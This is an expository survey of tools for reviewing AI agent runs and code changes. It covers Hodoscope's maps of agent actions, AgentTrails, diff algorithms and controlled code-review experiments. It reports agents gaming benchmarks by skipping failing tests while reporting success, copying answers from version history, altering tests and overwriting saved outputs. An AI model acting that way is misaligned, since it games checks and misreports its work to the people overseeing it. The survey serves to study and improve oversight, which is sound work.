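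Their own experiments covered only position, length and angle, and the lower ranks relied on theory and earlier research. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (2010), Jeffrey Heer and Michael Bostock repeated the test online with paid crowd workers and added area. They had little control over the workers' screens or surroundings, but they reproduced the main ranking. They also found that people judged area less accurately than position.

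Colour comes last here, although Wolfe and Horowitz class it as an undoubted guide to attention. The two findings are compatible, because a red dot can show a reviewer where to look even though a shade of red is a poor way to show how many files an agent deleted. All of this concerns reading amounts correctly from an honestly drawn chart. A reviewer can read the number of deleted files perfectly and still not know whether deleting them was a mistake.

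### Three ways to compare two runs

*Visual Comparison for Information Visualization* (Gleicher et al., 2011) divides comparison displays into three basic designs. A designer can put the objects side by side, overlay them in the same space, or compute the difference and draw it. Many displays combine these designs.

Suppose two agents attempt the to-do task. Agent A behaves as before. Agent B investigates the failed test and corrects the command. Side by side, their runs look like this:

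| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the code | Reads the code |
| 2 | Adds the button and delete command | Adds the button and delete command |
| 3 | Runs the tests, one fails | Runs the tests, one fails |
| 4 | Marks the failed test as "skip" | Limits the command to the user's own tasks |
| 5 | Runs the tests, no failures | Runs the tests, no failures |
| 6 | Reports success | Reports success |

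This layout shows each run in full, but the reviewer has to match steps across runs by eye. That is easy with six steps in neat rows, but with 300 steps in different orders, the reviewer would face much the same problem as participants comparing photographs in the experiments by Rensink and colleagues.

An overlay of the runs would draw one path for steps 1 to 3, split it in two at step 4, and join it again at step 5, so the reviewer could immediately see where the runs diverge. But with 50 runs, the paths could become as tangled as the wires in a LabVIEW program.

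A drawing of the difference would show only step 4. It is the quickest to read and takes the reviewer directly to the fault. But it leaves out the context, and it depends on a rule for which steps count as the same. Here the rule treats step 5 as identical in both runs, although agent A ran one fewer test. The drawing would also be blank if both agents had skipped the test.

### Maps of thousands of actions

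Many tools display a single run, but a team with thousands of runs must first decide which ones to open. The field of visual analytics deals with such problems. James Thomas and Kristin Cook defined it in 2005 as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In practice, software counts and groups the data, and a person explores the results.

Many of these tools follow a sequence that Ben Shneiderman recommended in 1996: overview first, then zoom and filter, then details on demand. A reviewer might start with a chart of all the runs, hide those that changed no tests, and open the log of one that remains. Shneiderman offered the sequence as design advice, not as a finding about accuracy. Its weakness for reviewing is that people look at details only where something in the overview prompts them to.

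Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, applied a similar sequence to more than 63,000 agent actions. Their tool, Hodoscope, is for finding misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. It relies on the idea that misbehaviour is often distinctive, so one model will do it more than others, or the same model will do it more on some tasks than on others. The tool draws a map in four steps:

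1. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words each. One line says what the agent did, and the other gives its likely reason. The instructions tell the model to leave out names of files and libraries, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
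3. A method called t-SNE places each summary as a dot on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together.
4. The tool estimates how densely each group's dots cover every part of the map. A group may be one model, or one type of task. The tool then subtracts the average density of the other groups, and colours an area red where the chosen group is denser and blue where it is sparser.

In symbols, the colour at point p for group g depends on

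Δ(p) = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

If three models have densities of 6, 1 and 1 at a point on the map, the difference for the first model is 5, and the area turns red. The reviewer clicks on dots there, reads the original actions and decides whether anything is wrong. The tool can also rank the actions in a list for reviewers who prefer one. The ranking gives more weight to red areas but draws from across the map, so that the reviewer doesn't open ten examples of the same behaviour in a row.

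### What Hodoscope found

The most important discovery was in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that its makers have removed from real software. When Zhong and colleagues compared models, they saw a red cluster for MiniMax-M2.5. In the actions in that cluster, the agent searched the project's version history, found the original code and copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole and retested the models, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each.

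The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is strong evidence, because the fault was previously unknown and other people confirmed it by a different method. The four smaller drops are less certain. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, each of these drops amounts to only two tasks, and some of that could be ordinary variation between runs.

The other two cases were rediscoveries. One was a similar loophole in SWE-bench, where agents repair known software faults. iQuest-Coder-V1 had used the project history there. Only 79 of 4,006 actions involved this, but they formed a visible cluster. The other case came from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. The map separated several kinds of cheating, such as changing the tests and adding code for special cases. Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench,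 so they were unusually well prepared to recognise what they saw.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how far down a list of actions the first clear case of misbehaviour appeared. These are averages over ten repetitions:

| Order of the list | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope's full ranking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
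| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The reported gain over random order is a 6- to 23-fold reduction in review effort. On Commit0, however, the six-fold reduction means opening one action instead of six. Comparing groups, the tool's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two cases, starting with whatever the model did most often worked nearly as well.

In this measurement, a program with fixed rules decided which actions were misbehaviour, and no reviewers took part. The figures therefore assume that a person would recognise each instance immediately, which may be optimistic. When Zhong and colleagues showed the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 one of the actions that exploited the project history, it classified the action as routine and identified the problem only after reading a report of the loophole. A person who didn't know that the history contained the answers could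 easily make the same mistake. In the case studies, the researchers were the reviewers. They needed under ten minutes and at most 12 actions per case, but nobody has reported how long other people would take or how many harmless clusters they would flag.

Zhong and colleagues also gave AI monitors six examples of cheating from the map. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, GPT-4.1's hit rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus too much on specific patterns. Planted targets had a similarly narrow effect on the people Becker and colleagues tested.

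### Faults that the map can hide

Hodoscope's summaries deliberately leave out detail, which may be where the fault is. "Added a command to delete finished tasks" describes both agent A's faulty command and a correct one, so both would land in about the same place on the map. The skipped test is more likely to stand out, because disabling a test is a different kind of action from repairing code. The summarising model also states the agent's likely reason, and may supply an innocent one that the agent never had. Without summaries, the tool took ten times as long to reach the SWE-bench fault, so keeping the full text isn't an easy solution. A reviewer can click on any dot to read the original action, but needs a reason to choose that dot.

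A flat map also can't preserve all the distances between points that have 3,072 dimensions. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson showed that the size of a cluster on such a map, and the gap between two clusters, may mean nothing. People read position more accurately than any other feature of a chart, so a reviewer may see two distant clusters and wrongly conclude that the behaviours are very different. Zhong and colleagues redrew the map for each of their ten repetitions, using a different half of the actions each time, and the known faults stayed near the top of the list. The distortion did not hide those faults, but the test can't show whether it hides unknown ones.

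A more basic problem is that the map doesn't show faults that all the groups share equally. If the three models in the earlier example all have a density of 6, the difference is zero and the area gets no colour. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. On Commit0, at least five models appear to have benefited from the loophole, and it showed up on the map because one of them used it much more than the others. Models with similar training could well share habits more evenly.

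Comparing one model's behavior under different conditions can reveal a habit that every model has, provided that the habit appears more often under one condition. On ImpossibleBench, for example, Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's behavior on ordinary tasks and on impossible ones. This comparison would not expose a model that skips failing tests equally often on both kinds of task.

Hodoscope can also miss very rare faults, because a single action doesn't form a cluster. It would be little help to a team reviewing one new button, and is better suited to one that has thousands of runs and wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

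### Aligning runs in a shared graph

Hodoscope treats actions as separate dots, so its map doesn't show how one action led to another. The prototype in *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) keeps those connections by turning each log into a provenance graph, which shows where every result came from. Its nodes are tool calls and the files and values that the calls used or produced. If one call creates a file and a later call names that file, the tool links the two calls, even if they are hundreds of lines apart in the log. This kind of grouping saved a lot of search in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem.

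When two calls share only a value or a search term, AgentTrails records a possible link, and a language model helps refine the graph. The tool keeps these uncertain links distinct from the exact ones so that a reviewer can check them.

To compare runs, AgentTrails describes each call by features such as its tool, inputs, outputs, neighbours in the graph and the original data it depends on. It scores the similarity of two calls on each feature from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. It then merges similar calls from different runs into one node and merges their links too. In the resulting overlay, larger nodes and thicker lines come from more runs, and colours show which runs. Reviewers can hide parts that come from few runs or from low-scoring ones.

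In an example from cancer genetics, Wu and colleagues compared the three highest-scoring runs on one task. The best run went directly from loading two datasets to filtering, joining and analysing them. The other two contained extra calls that branched off this path. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could remove such calls or improve the agent's instructions. But three runs are too few to show that the extra calls caused the lower scores, and an extra call could also be a useful check.

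*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) groups a coding agent's steps into phases and draws bands that show how runs move between phases, so that users can compare successful runs with failed ones. *Atlas* (2026) also criticizes chronological logs, and links an agent's decisions to its research goals.

The evidence for AgentTrails is weaker than for Hodoscope. It consists of two demonstrations by the tool's makers, with no user study and no newly discovered fault that others have confirmed. Wu and colleagues have marked all 234 correct links in ten logs by hand and call the first results promising, but they give no accuracy figures. They also say the similarity weights need tuning and they haven't tested the tool on very long logs or large collections.

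Mistakes in alignment could hide important differences between runs. If the tool merges agent A's second test run with agent B's because both used the same command on the same project, the shared node hides that agent A ran one test fewer. Thick lines can also mislead, because they show what most runs did, not what was right. If nine of ten agents skip the failed test, the thickest line shows the skip, and the one agent that repaired the code looks like the anomaly.

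## How diff tools decide what a reviewer sees, and tests of their output

A merged graph of agent runs depends on a rule for which steps count as the same, and a diff of two files depends on a similar rule for lines of code. The files don't record how one became the other, so a diff is a computed guess at what changed. The diff tool displays one of many possible edit scripts, which are lists of deletions and insertions that would turn the old file into the new one. Some of these scripts are much closer than others to what the author did.

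### Myers's algorithm

Git, the version control system behind GitHub, compares files by default with the algorithm that Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, designed to find a script with as few deletions and insertions as possible. In Myers's own example, the old version has seven symbols and the new one has six. Each letter can stand for a line of code:

- Old: A B C A B B A
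- New: C B A B A C

A diff corresponds to a path through a grid with the old lines along the top and the new lines down the side. The path runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step to the right deletes an old line, and a step down inserts a new one. A diagonal step keeps a line, and is possible only where the old and new lines are identical. The path with the fewest rightward and downward steps gives the shortest edit script.

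The algorithm works out how far a path can get with no edits, then with one, then with two, and so on. It takes every free diagonal step it can, and for each diagonal of the grid it stores only the furthest point reached. Here a path with no edits can't leave the corner, because A and C differ. Deleting A and B leads to the C, which the path keeps. The first path to reach the opposite corner has five edits:

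```
- A
- B
  C
+ B
  A
  B
- B
  A
+ C
```

If the files have N and M lines and the script keeps L of them, the number of edits is

D = N + M − 2L

which is 7 + 6 − 8 = 5 here. The algorithm's running time grows at most in proportion to (N + M) × D, so it is fast when little has changed.

This script keeps the lines C, A, B, A. Scripts that keep B, A, B, A or C, B, B, A also need five edits. Because all three have the same edit count, the details of the search determine which one the reviewer sees.

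### Braces that match the wrong function

Such ties can mislead a reviewer, because code is full of repeated lines. Suppose an agent adds a function called `archive` below an existing one called `finish`. A diff could look like this:

```
  function finish(task) {
    task.done = true;
+   save(task);
+ }
+
+ function archive(task) {
+   task.archived = true;
    save(task);
  }
```

The diff pairs the old closing brace of `finish` with the closing brace of `archive`. It looks as if the agent changed the end of `finish`, which it never touched. The natural version also has five insertions:

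```
  function finish(task) {
    task.done = true;
    save(task);
  }
+
+ function archive(task) {
+   task.archived = true;
+   save(task);
+ }
```

The mailing-list post *One case where patience diff does much better* describes the same mistake in the comparison tool difflib, which tended to make it when a lot of unchanged code followed the new function.

Patience diff, which BitTorrent's creator Bram Cohen invented, avoids many of these mistakes by starting with distinctive lines:

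1. It finds the lines that occur exactly once in each version.
2. It keeps the largest set of them that appears in the same order in both, and treats these as fixed points.
3. It repeats the process in each gap between fixed points, where a line that was common in the whole file may now be unique.

In the example, `function finish(task) {` and `task.done = true;` occur once in each version, but `save(task);` occurs twice in the new one. A tool that matches the two unique lines first and then works down from them will pair the rest of `finish` correctly.

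Sometimes a gap has no unique lines. *The patience diff algorithm* (2017) points out that patience is only a way of matching up lines, not a complete diff algorithm, so it needs another rule for these gaps. According to a code comment in *Delete PatienceDiff*, JGit, a version of Git written in Java, used a crude rule that replaced all of one sequence with all of the other. Histogram diff, a later refinement, uses the rarest shared line when it can't find a unique one.

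*How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) compared the Myers and Histogram algorithms on 14 open-source Java projects. The algorithms marked different lines as changed in only 1.4% to 7.6% of modified files, depending on the project. Two of the researchers then judged the diffs for 377 changes on which the algorithms disagreed, checking whether each diff left unmodified lines unmarked and grouped related changes together.

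| Better diff | Code (243 changes) | Comments and other text (134 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 62.6% | 13.4% |
| Myers | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| No difference | 20.6% | 71.6% |

In one case, a developer inserted a check for a missing file path above an existing assignment. The Myers algorithm kept some braces and blank lines as unchanged but showed the unchanged assignment as deleted and added again. The Histogram algorithm aligned the two versions on the assignment and showed the check as new code.

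Histogram seems the better choice for code, and switching to it takes no effort, but the gain is small because the algorithms usually agree. Even in the project with the most disagreement, where they differed on 7.6% of files, Histogram would improve fewer than 5 files in 100 if it gave the better diff in 62.6% of those cases.

The Myers and Histogram algorithms can also both fail on the same change. In *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences*, Yagi and Hayashi (2024) show a change in which a developer deleted two methods and added comments to the remaining ones. Myers matched the new comments with those of the deleted methods, and Histogram didn't find the natural diff either. Yagi and Hayashi propose letting users click on a line that looks wrongly matched. The tool then removes the corresponding step from the grid and searches again. In their simulation, fewer than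 four clicks repaired 92% of the poor diffs if every click was the best possible one. However, reviewers of an agent's work often don't know the right diff in advance, as the simulated user did.

### Moved code

Paths through Myers's grid go only right and down, so the lines that a script keeps must stay in the same order. The algorithm can't represent a move. Suppose an agent moves a 20-line function below 200 lines of other code and alters one line on the way:

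```
- function clearFinished(user) {
-   const filter = { done: true, owner: user.id };
-   (18 more deleted lines)

  (200 unchanged lines)

+ function clearFinished(user) {
+   const filter = { done: true };
+   (18 more added lines)
```

The diff has 20 deleted lines and 20 added lines. Nineteen of the added lines are identical to deleted ones, and the other contains the fault that deletes everyone's tasks. To find it, the reviewer has to compare two distant blocks line by line. A reviewer who recognises the function and assumes it has only moved will miss the fault.

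The diff tool BDiff (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for moved and copied blocks. It lists the possible pairings of lines and blocks, then uses a standard assignment algorithm to choose a set that keeps the edit script short. In the example, it could show one moved block with one altered line inside it.

Lu and colleagues asked five software engineers and five graduate students to score diffs of 300 real changes from 1 to 6. The average scores were 5.73 for BDiff, 4.61 for Git's default and 4.09 for GumTree, a tool that compares the structure of programs. The raters had the author's description of each change, so they were judging how well a diff conveyed a known intention, which is easier than finding out whether the code does something else. Some found BDiff's output chaotic when many moves and copies overlapped, and preferred Git's.

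In a second test, a program made random edits to 3,000 files and recorded them. BDiff identified 95% of all edits but only about 83% of the block moves and copies. These figures may be optimistic, because the program made only the seven kinds of edit that BDiff can recognise, with the same settings.

Lu and colleagues also had two language models write diffs. GPT-5-mini scored 4.13 and Qwen3-32B scored 1.53, and raters reported missing edits and wrong line numbers. Both models are small by current standards, so newer ones may do better. But conventional software computes a valid diff in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to have an agent write the diff of its own work.

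### Matching syntax trees

Structural tools first convert each version of a program into an abstract syntax tree. In such a tree, a function is a node, its statements are branches below it, and the names and values in each statement are the leaves. The best-known tool of this kind is GumTree, from Falleri, Morandat and colleagues (2014), in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing*. It works in three steps:

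1. From the top of the trees downwards, it finds the largest branches that are identical in both versions and pairs them.
2. From the bottom upwards, it pairs larger nodes, such as two versions of a function, if enough of what they contain already matches. It then looks for more pairs inside them.
3. It turns the pairs into an edit script. *A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) lists the four possible operations: insert, delete, update and move.

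For `clearFinished`, the first step would pair the unchanged statements wherever they now are, and the second would pair the two versions of the function. The script would then contain a move of the function and a small deletion inside it. The result is still a guess because GumTree uses shortcuts. Finding the shortest script that includes moves is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

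Short scripts can also be misleading. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) give an example from a real project, where a developer moved almost the whole body of the method `getAllPaths` into a new method, `getAllPathsWork`, and had the old method call the new one. GumTree paired the old `getAllPaths` with `getAllPathsWork` because they had the most code in common. That made the script shorter, but the diff looked as if the developer had renamed the method.

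Falleri and colleagues used the length of an edit script as a proxy for the effort of understanding it, and many later researchers did the same. *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing* (2020) reviews several successors to GumTree whose makers reported shorter scripts, and it also aims to shorten them. The `getAllPaths` example shows why length is a weak test, since the correct account of that change was the longer one.

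### Matching that recognises refactorings

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a variable or splitting a long function. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a tree diff on top of RefactoringMiner, a tool that detects refactorings in Java. Unlike GumTree, which treats every language alike and compares one pair of files at a time, it uses the rules of Java and all the files in a commit:

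1. It pairs classes, methods and fields that have the same signature (roughly, the same name and types of input).
2. It compares the statements of the remaining methods within each pair of classes. Two statements match if substituting names or other small parts makes them identical, which reveals renamed methods and variables.
3. It pairs renamed or moved classes by the methods and fields that they share.
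4. It looks for the remaining methods in other files.

The tool also follows calls. If a call to a new method has replaced code in an existing one, the tool looks for the missing code in the new method. This gives the right answer for `getAllPaths`.

To score the tools, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis made an answer key for 800 bug fixes and 188 commits with refactorings. Precision is the share of a tool's pairings that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's pairings that the tool finds. These are the results for whole statements and declarations:

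| Tool | Bug fixes: precision | Bug fixes: recall | Refactorings: precision | Refactorings: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GumTree 3.0 (simple version) | 99.1% | 98.5% | 91.7% | 73.9% |
| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The tools hardly differ on bug fixes, which are usually small, but GumTree missed about a quarter of the pairings on refactorings. The gap between GumTree and RefactoringMiner was widest where a developer had merged duplicated code into one place. GumTree can pair each piece of code with only one other piece, so it found 10.3% of those pairings, compared with 98.4% for RefactoringMiner.

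RefactoringMiner's near-perfect scores deserve some caution, because the people who built the tool also made the answer key. They made it by correcting or combining the output of the tools under test by hand. Usually only one of them inspected each diff, and their criteria for a good diff included visual appeal. They discussed or voted on the cases they were unsure about, which were about 3% of the total. The large gap on refactorings is probably real, since the examples make clear why GumTree fails, but RefactoringMiner might not score above 99% against a key made by independent judges.

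Raters in the BDiff study even scored GumTree below Git's plain line diff, partly because GumTree had trouble with XML files, which made up a third of the sample. Three of the five engineers also found its output hard to understand. Pairing code more accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a display that reviewers like.

### New displays built on existing matching

*ChangePrism* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2025) uses colour to show RefactoringMiner's results in a diff. Additions are green, deletions red and modifications yellow. Refactorings appear in three shades of blue, and purple marks "micro-changes", small edits such as wrapping code in a condition. A miniature map of each file shows where the colours are, so a reviewer can find the heavily changed parts before reading. However, by Wolfe and Horowitz's rules, each of the seven colours stands out less than it would alone.

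The blue label could also wrongly reassure reviewers. In the case study by Chen and colleagues, ChangePrism marks the addition of the Java keyword `synchronized` to two methods as a refactoring. That keyword stops several threads from running the methods on the same object at once, so it can change how the program behaves and may even make it freeze. A reviewer who skips blue code because refactorings are supposed to be harmless would miss this change. Chen and colleagues leave marking behavioural changes to future work. They also haven't tested ChangePrism with users, whereas developers have tried RAID, an earlier tool that marks refactorings in GitHub's diffs.

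*D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) presents a tool for handling changes that are in the wrong commit. An agent might put half of a bug fix into one commit and the other half into the next, together with an unrelated edit. Ordinary tools show one commit's diff at a time, but D-Diff shows three versions of a file side by side, so the user can see both diffs and move lines from one commit to the other by editing the middle version.

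Eight computer science students sorted such changes with D-Diff and with a common code editor. The median time was 230 seconds with D-Diff and 530 with the editor, and every student was faster with D-Diff. With the editor, they switched views an average of 18.6 times per task. Muto and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, although eight people are too few to rule one out. The errors in the tasks also suited D-Diff, because the researchers had created them by moving whole lines, and D-Diff can move a whole line with one click. D-Diff removed the need to remember the other diff, but with either tool students did worst when a single line contained changes that belonged to both commits, and some didn't notice that the line needed splitting.

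### Comparing behaviour instead of text

All of these tools compare the code itself. A reviewer can also compare the program's behavior before and after a change by running both versions under the same conditions and displaying the differences.

With screenshots, software compares the two images pixel by pixel and outlines the areas that differ by more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too low, the software flags harmless differences such as a clock or slightly different font smoothing, and if it is too high, a small misplaced icon goes unmarked. The comparison would miss the fault in the to-do application for the same reason as the screen recording.

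For tests, the software compares results or saved outputs. A one-line change from "40 passed" to "39 passed, 1 skipped" is much easier to notice than the word "skip" in a long diff. But an agent can replace a saved output with whatever the new code produces so that the test passes. Comparing saved outputs helps only if the software shows the reviewer that replacement.

A third option is to compare the program's data. Suppose a database has tasks from two users, and one of them, Ana, presses the button:

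| Task | Owner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy milk | Ana | Finished | Deleted |
| Pay rent | Ana | Open | Open |
| Book flight | Ben | Finished | Deleted |

Even a reviewer who can't read the database command can see the fault in the last row, but that row appears only because someone put Ben's task in the database.

Text diffs cover every changed line but don't show the consequences, and behavioural diffs show consequences only for the situations that someone ran. This makes them good complements:

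| Display | Errors it can make visible | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Line diff | Any altered line, including a skipped test | A small alteration in a moved block, or damage to code that didn't change |
| Diff with moves or syntax trees | An alteration inside moved code | Changes in code that the tool pairs wrongly |
| Refactoring-aware diff | An edit mixed in with renaming or with moves between files | A change in behaviour that the tool labels as a refactoring |
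| Screenshot comparison | A missing button or broken layout | Anything off the screen, such as lost data |
| Test comparison | Changed results and newly skipped tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Data comparison | Changes to the wrong records | Faults that need data or users absent from the run |

### Accurate matching and finding bugs

None of these evaluations planted bugs in changes and counted how many of the bugs reviewers caught with each kind of diff. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis scored pairings of code, Lu and colleagues and Nugroho and colleagues collected judgements of quality, and Muto and colleagues mainly showed that people sorted changes faster. Better matching could plausibly help reviewers find bugs, because someone who doesn't have to compare 19 identical pairs of lines has more time for the pair that differs. It could also make them miss bugs if they learn to skip whatever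 the tool marks as moved. Other features of a diff, such as the order of the files, may matter as much.

An experiment could settle this for the `clearFinished` example by giving one group of reviewers the line diff and another a diff that shows the move, with some moved functions faulty and others correct. A perfect mapping would lead the second group to the line that no longer mentions the owner. They would still have to realise that the function now deletes other people's tasks, and we can't tell from the mapping's accuracy how many of them would.

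## Controlled experiments with code reviewers

Researchers have planted defects in code to test whether changing the order of files, splitting mixed changes, or using checklists affects the number of defects reviewers catch. Most of these experiments are small, and several found no difference.

### The order of the files

GitHub and most other review tools list changed files alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a file's place in the list affects what reviewers find. They gave 106 people, 72 of them software developers, a Java change of five files with 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a defect, which the participants didn't know:

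- **Corner case.** According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount. The code tests for `membershipLevel > 2`, which leaves out level 2. This is the same kind of mistake as writing `age > 18` for `age >= 18`.
- **Missing break.** In a list of shipping charges by country, the entry for the UK lacks the `break` command that should end it, so the program goes on to apply the default charge as well.

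The file with the corner case came first for 56 participants, and the file with the missing break came first for the other 50. The researchers changed the order by renaming the files, so everyone saw an alphabetical list.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

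Fregnan and colleagues summarise the corner-case result as 64% lower odds of finding the defect when its file came last. Odds are the probability of finding the defect divided by the probability of missing it, so 64% lower odds doesn't mean a 64% lower probability. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a defect has odds of 1. Lowering the odds by 64% leaves 0.36, and the probability becomes

0.36 / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 26%

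The true effect could be much smaller or larger. With this many people, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from about 20% to 83%.

The researchers suggest that position matters less for the missing break because reviewers can recognise it as a pattern, whereas they have to compare the corner case with the documentation. One participant who found the missing break habitually checked for it everywhere. The explanation is plausible, but the difference may not be real. Reviewers found both defects less often in the last file, and the gap between the two effects is small enough to be due to chance.

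Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but 73% said the position of the corner-case defect made no difference to whether they found it. A team that asked its reviewers about file order would probably not have discovered the problem.

The experiment is also a small test of "satisfaction of search", the tendency of radiologists to miss a second abnormality after finding one. Twenty-six participants found both defects, and about 25 would be expected to if finding one had no influence on finding the other. The reviewers therefore showed no sign of stopping after the first defect, although reviewers in a real team have more reason to stop early.

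### File order in real projects

Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, of which 26,685 had comments from human reviewers. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and commenters. In their model, the odds of receiving any comment were roughly a quarter lower for the last of five files than for the first. Test files had about half the odds of other files. This suggests that reviewers could overlook the skipped test in the to-do application, which is in a test file, though they may simply have less to say about tests.

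Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked for missed bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it fixed a bug in it. The share of such files rose from 56.7% at the top of the list to 61.5% at position 30.

This is weak evidence that order matters. The correlation between a file's position and later bug fixes was only 0.02. The comparison also mixes position with size, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a 30th file, and large pull requests may have more bugs in every position. The measure of bugs is also imprecise, since more than half of all the files counted as buggy and some of the later fixes probably had nothing to do with the change under review.

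Many reviewers already ignore the default alphabetical order of files. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers commented on files out of this order in 44.6% of 23,241 pull requests. These reviews covered a larger share of the files, but perhaps only because thorough reviewers are more likely to depart from the order. In the survey for *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), only 10.2% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order the best.

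Fregnan and colleagues propose putting the most critical files first. This would shift reviewers' attention between files without increasing it, because some other file would then come last. In their experiment, the group that saw the corner case first found 52% of all the defects and the other group found 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reordering helps only if someone can tell in advance which file is the most dangerous. That isn't hard in the to-do application, where code that deletes data should come before code that draws a button. Reordering is worth doing even on such weak evidence because it takes almost no effort.

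### Splitting mixed changes

Agents and people often combine several purposes in one change, such as adding a feature and reorganising old code. Many teams ask authors to separate them. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues tested this practice in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019) with 28 people (12 professional developers and 16 graduate students). After practising on a small Java game, the participants reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. The changes gave an enemy new behaviour and moved a method that all the enemies shared. The researchers had planted three defects. Half of the participants saw the changes in one pull request, and half saw them split into two.

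| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 0.66 |

(Each group had 14 people who could find three defects each, hence 42.)

Splitting didn't help people find defects, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. The results are compatible with anything from 0.8 fewer defects per reviewer to 0.4 more.

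Di Biase and colleagues conclude that splitting changes reduces false alarms and recommend it as a best practice, but their evidence is thin. Six reviewers of unsplit changes raised a false alarm, compared with one reviewer of split changes, and an exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.03. The researchers also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Even if the difference is real, reviewers may not have become better at telling defects from correct code. Those who saw split changes also found slightly fewer defects, as would happen if they had only become more reluctant to report problems.

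An earlier experiment by Tao and Kim (2015) was more encouraging. According to di Biase and colleagues, it found that students did review tasks better when changes were separated, in about the same time. The later experiment was partly meant to replicate this result, but it didn't find that separating changes helped reviewers catch more defects.

Eye-tracking may help explain why. In 2006, Uwano and colleagues found that reviewers often read through all the code before examining particular lines, and that those who cut this scan short took longer to find defects. Sharif and colleagues replicated this in 2012. Reviewers of a split change have to get an overview twice, and the participants who reviewed split changes did spend more effort looking for context. That could cancel out the benefit of having less to read at once. But the eye-tracking studies show only that long scans and quick detection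 go together, and reviewer skill may explain both.

Splitting may help more when it turns a large change into small ones. Di Biase and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which people reviewed small changes more effectively than long, complex ones. A change of 100 lines may already have been small enough to review effectively without splitting.

### Checklists and instructions

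In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a checklist helps reviewers find security faults. They recruited 150 people online, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience, and gave them 160 lines of Java for registering users of a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

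One group received no special instructions. A second was told to look for security problems. The other two received the same instruction plus a checklist. One of these groups got a general checklist with 22 questions, and the other got a tailored one with only the seven relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
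| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 tailored questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received a single instruction, with or without a checklist, as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is again a ratio of odds. On average, the probability of finding each vulnerability rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about four and a half.

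The checklists had no detectable benefit over the instruction alone, even when every question was relevant. Detection of MD5 was 7 percentage points higher with the tailored checklist than with the instruction alone (95% confidence interval −13 to +28), so a useful benefit remains possible. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the code that protects passwords, but the reviewer still has to know that MD5 is unsafe. Among reviewers given only the instruction who missed MD5, the most common explanation was lack of knowledge or experience.

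The effect of the instruction resembles that of telling people which object in a photograph would change, as Rensink and colleagues did. But some of the gain may come from reviewers being more willing to report a vulnerability, rather than better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Braz and colleagues can't separate the two because they analysed only the vulnerabilities found.

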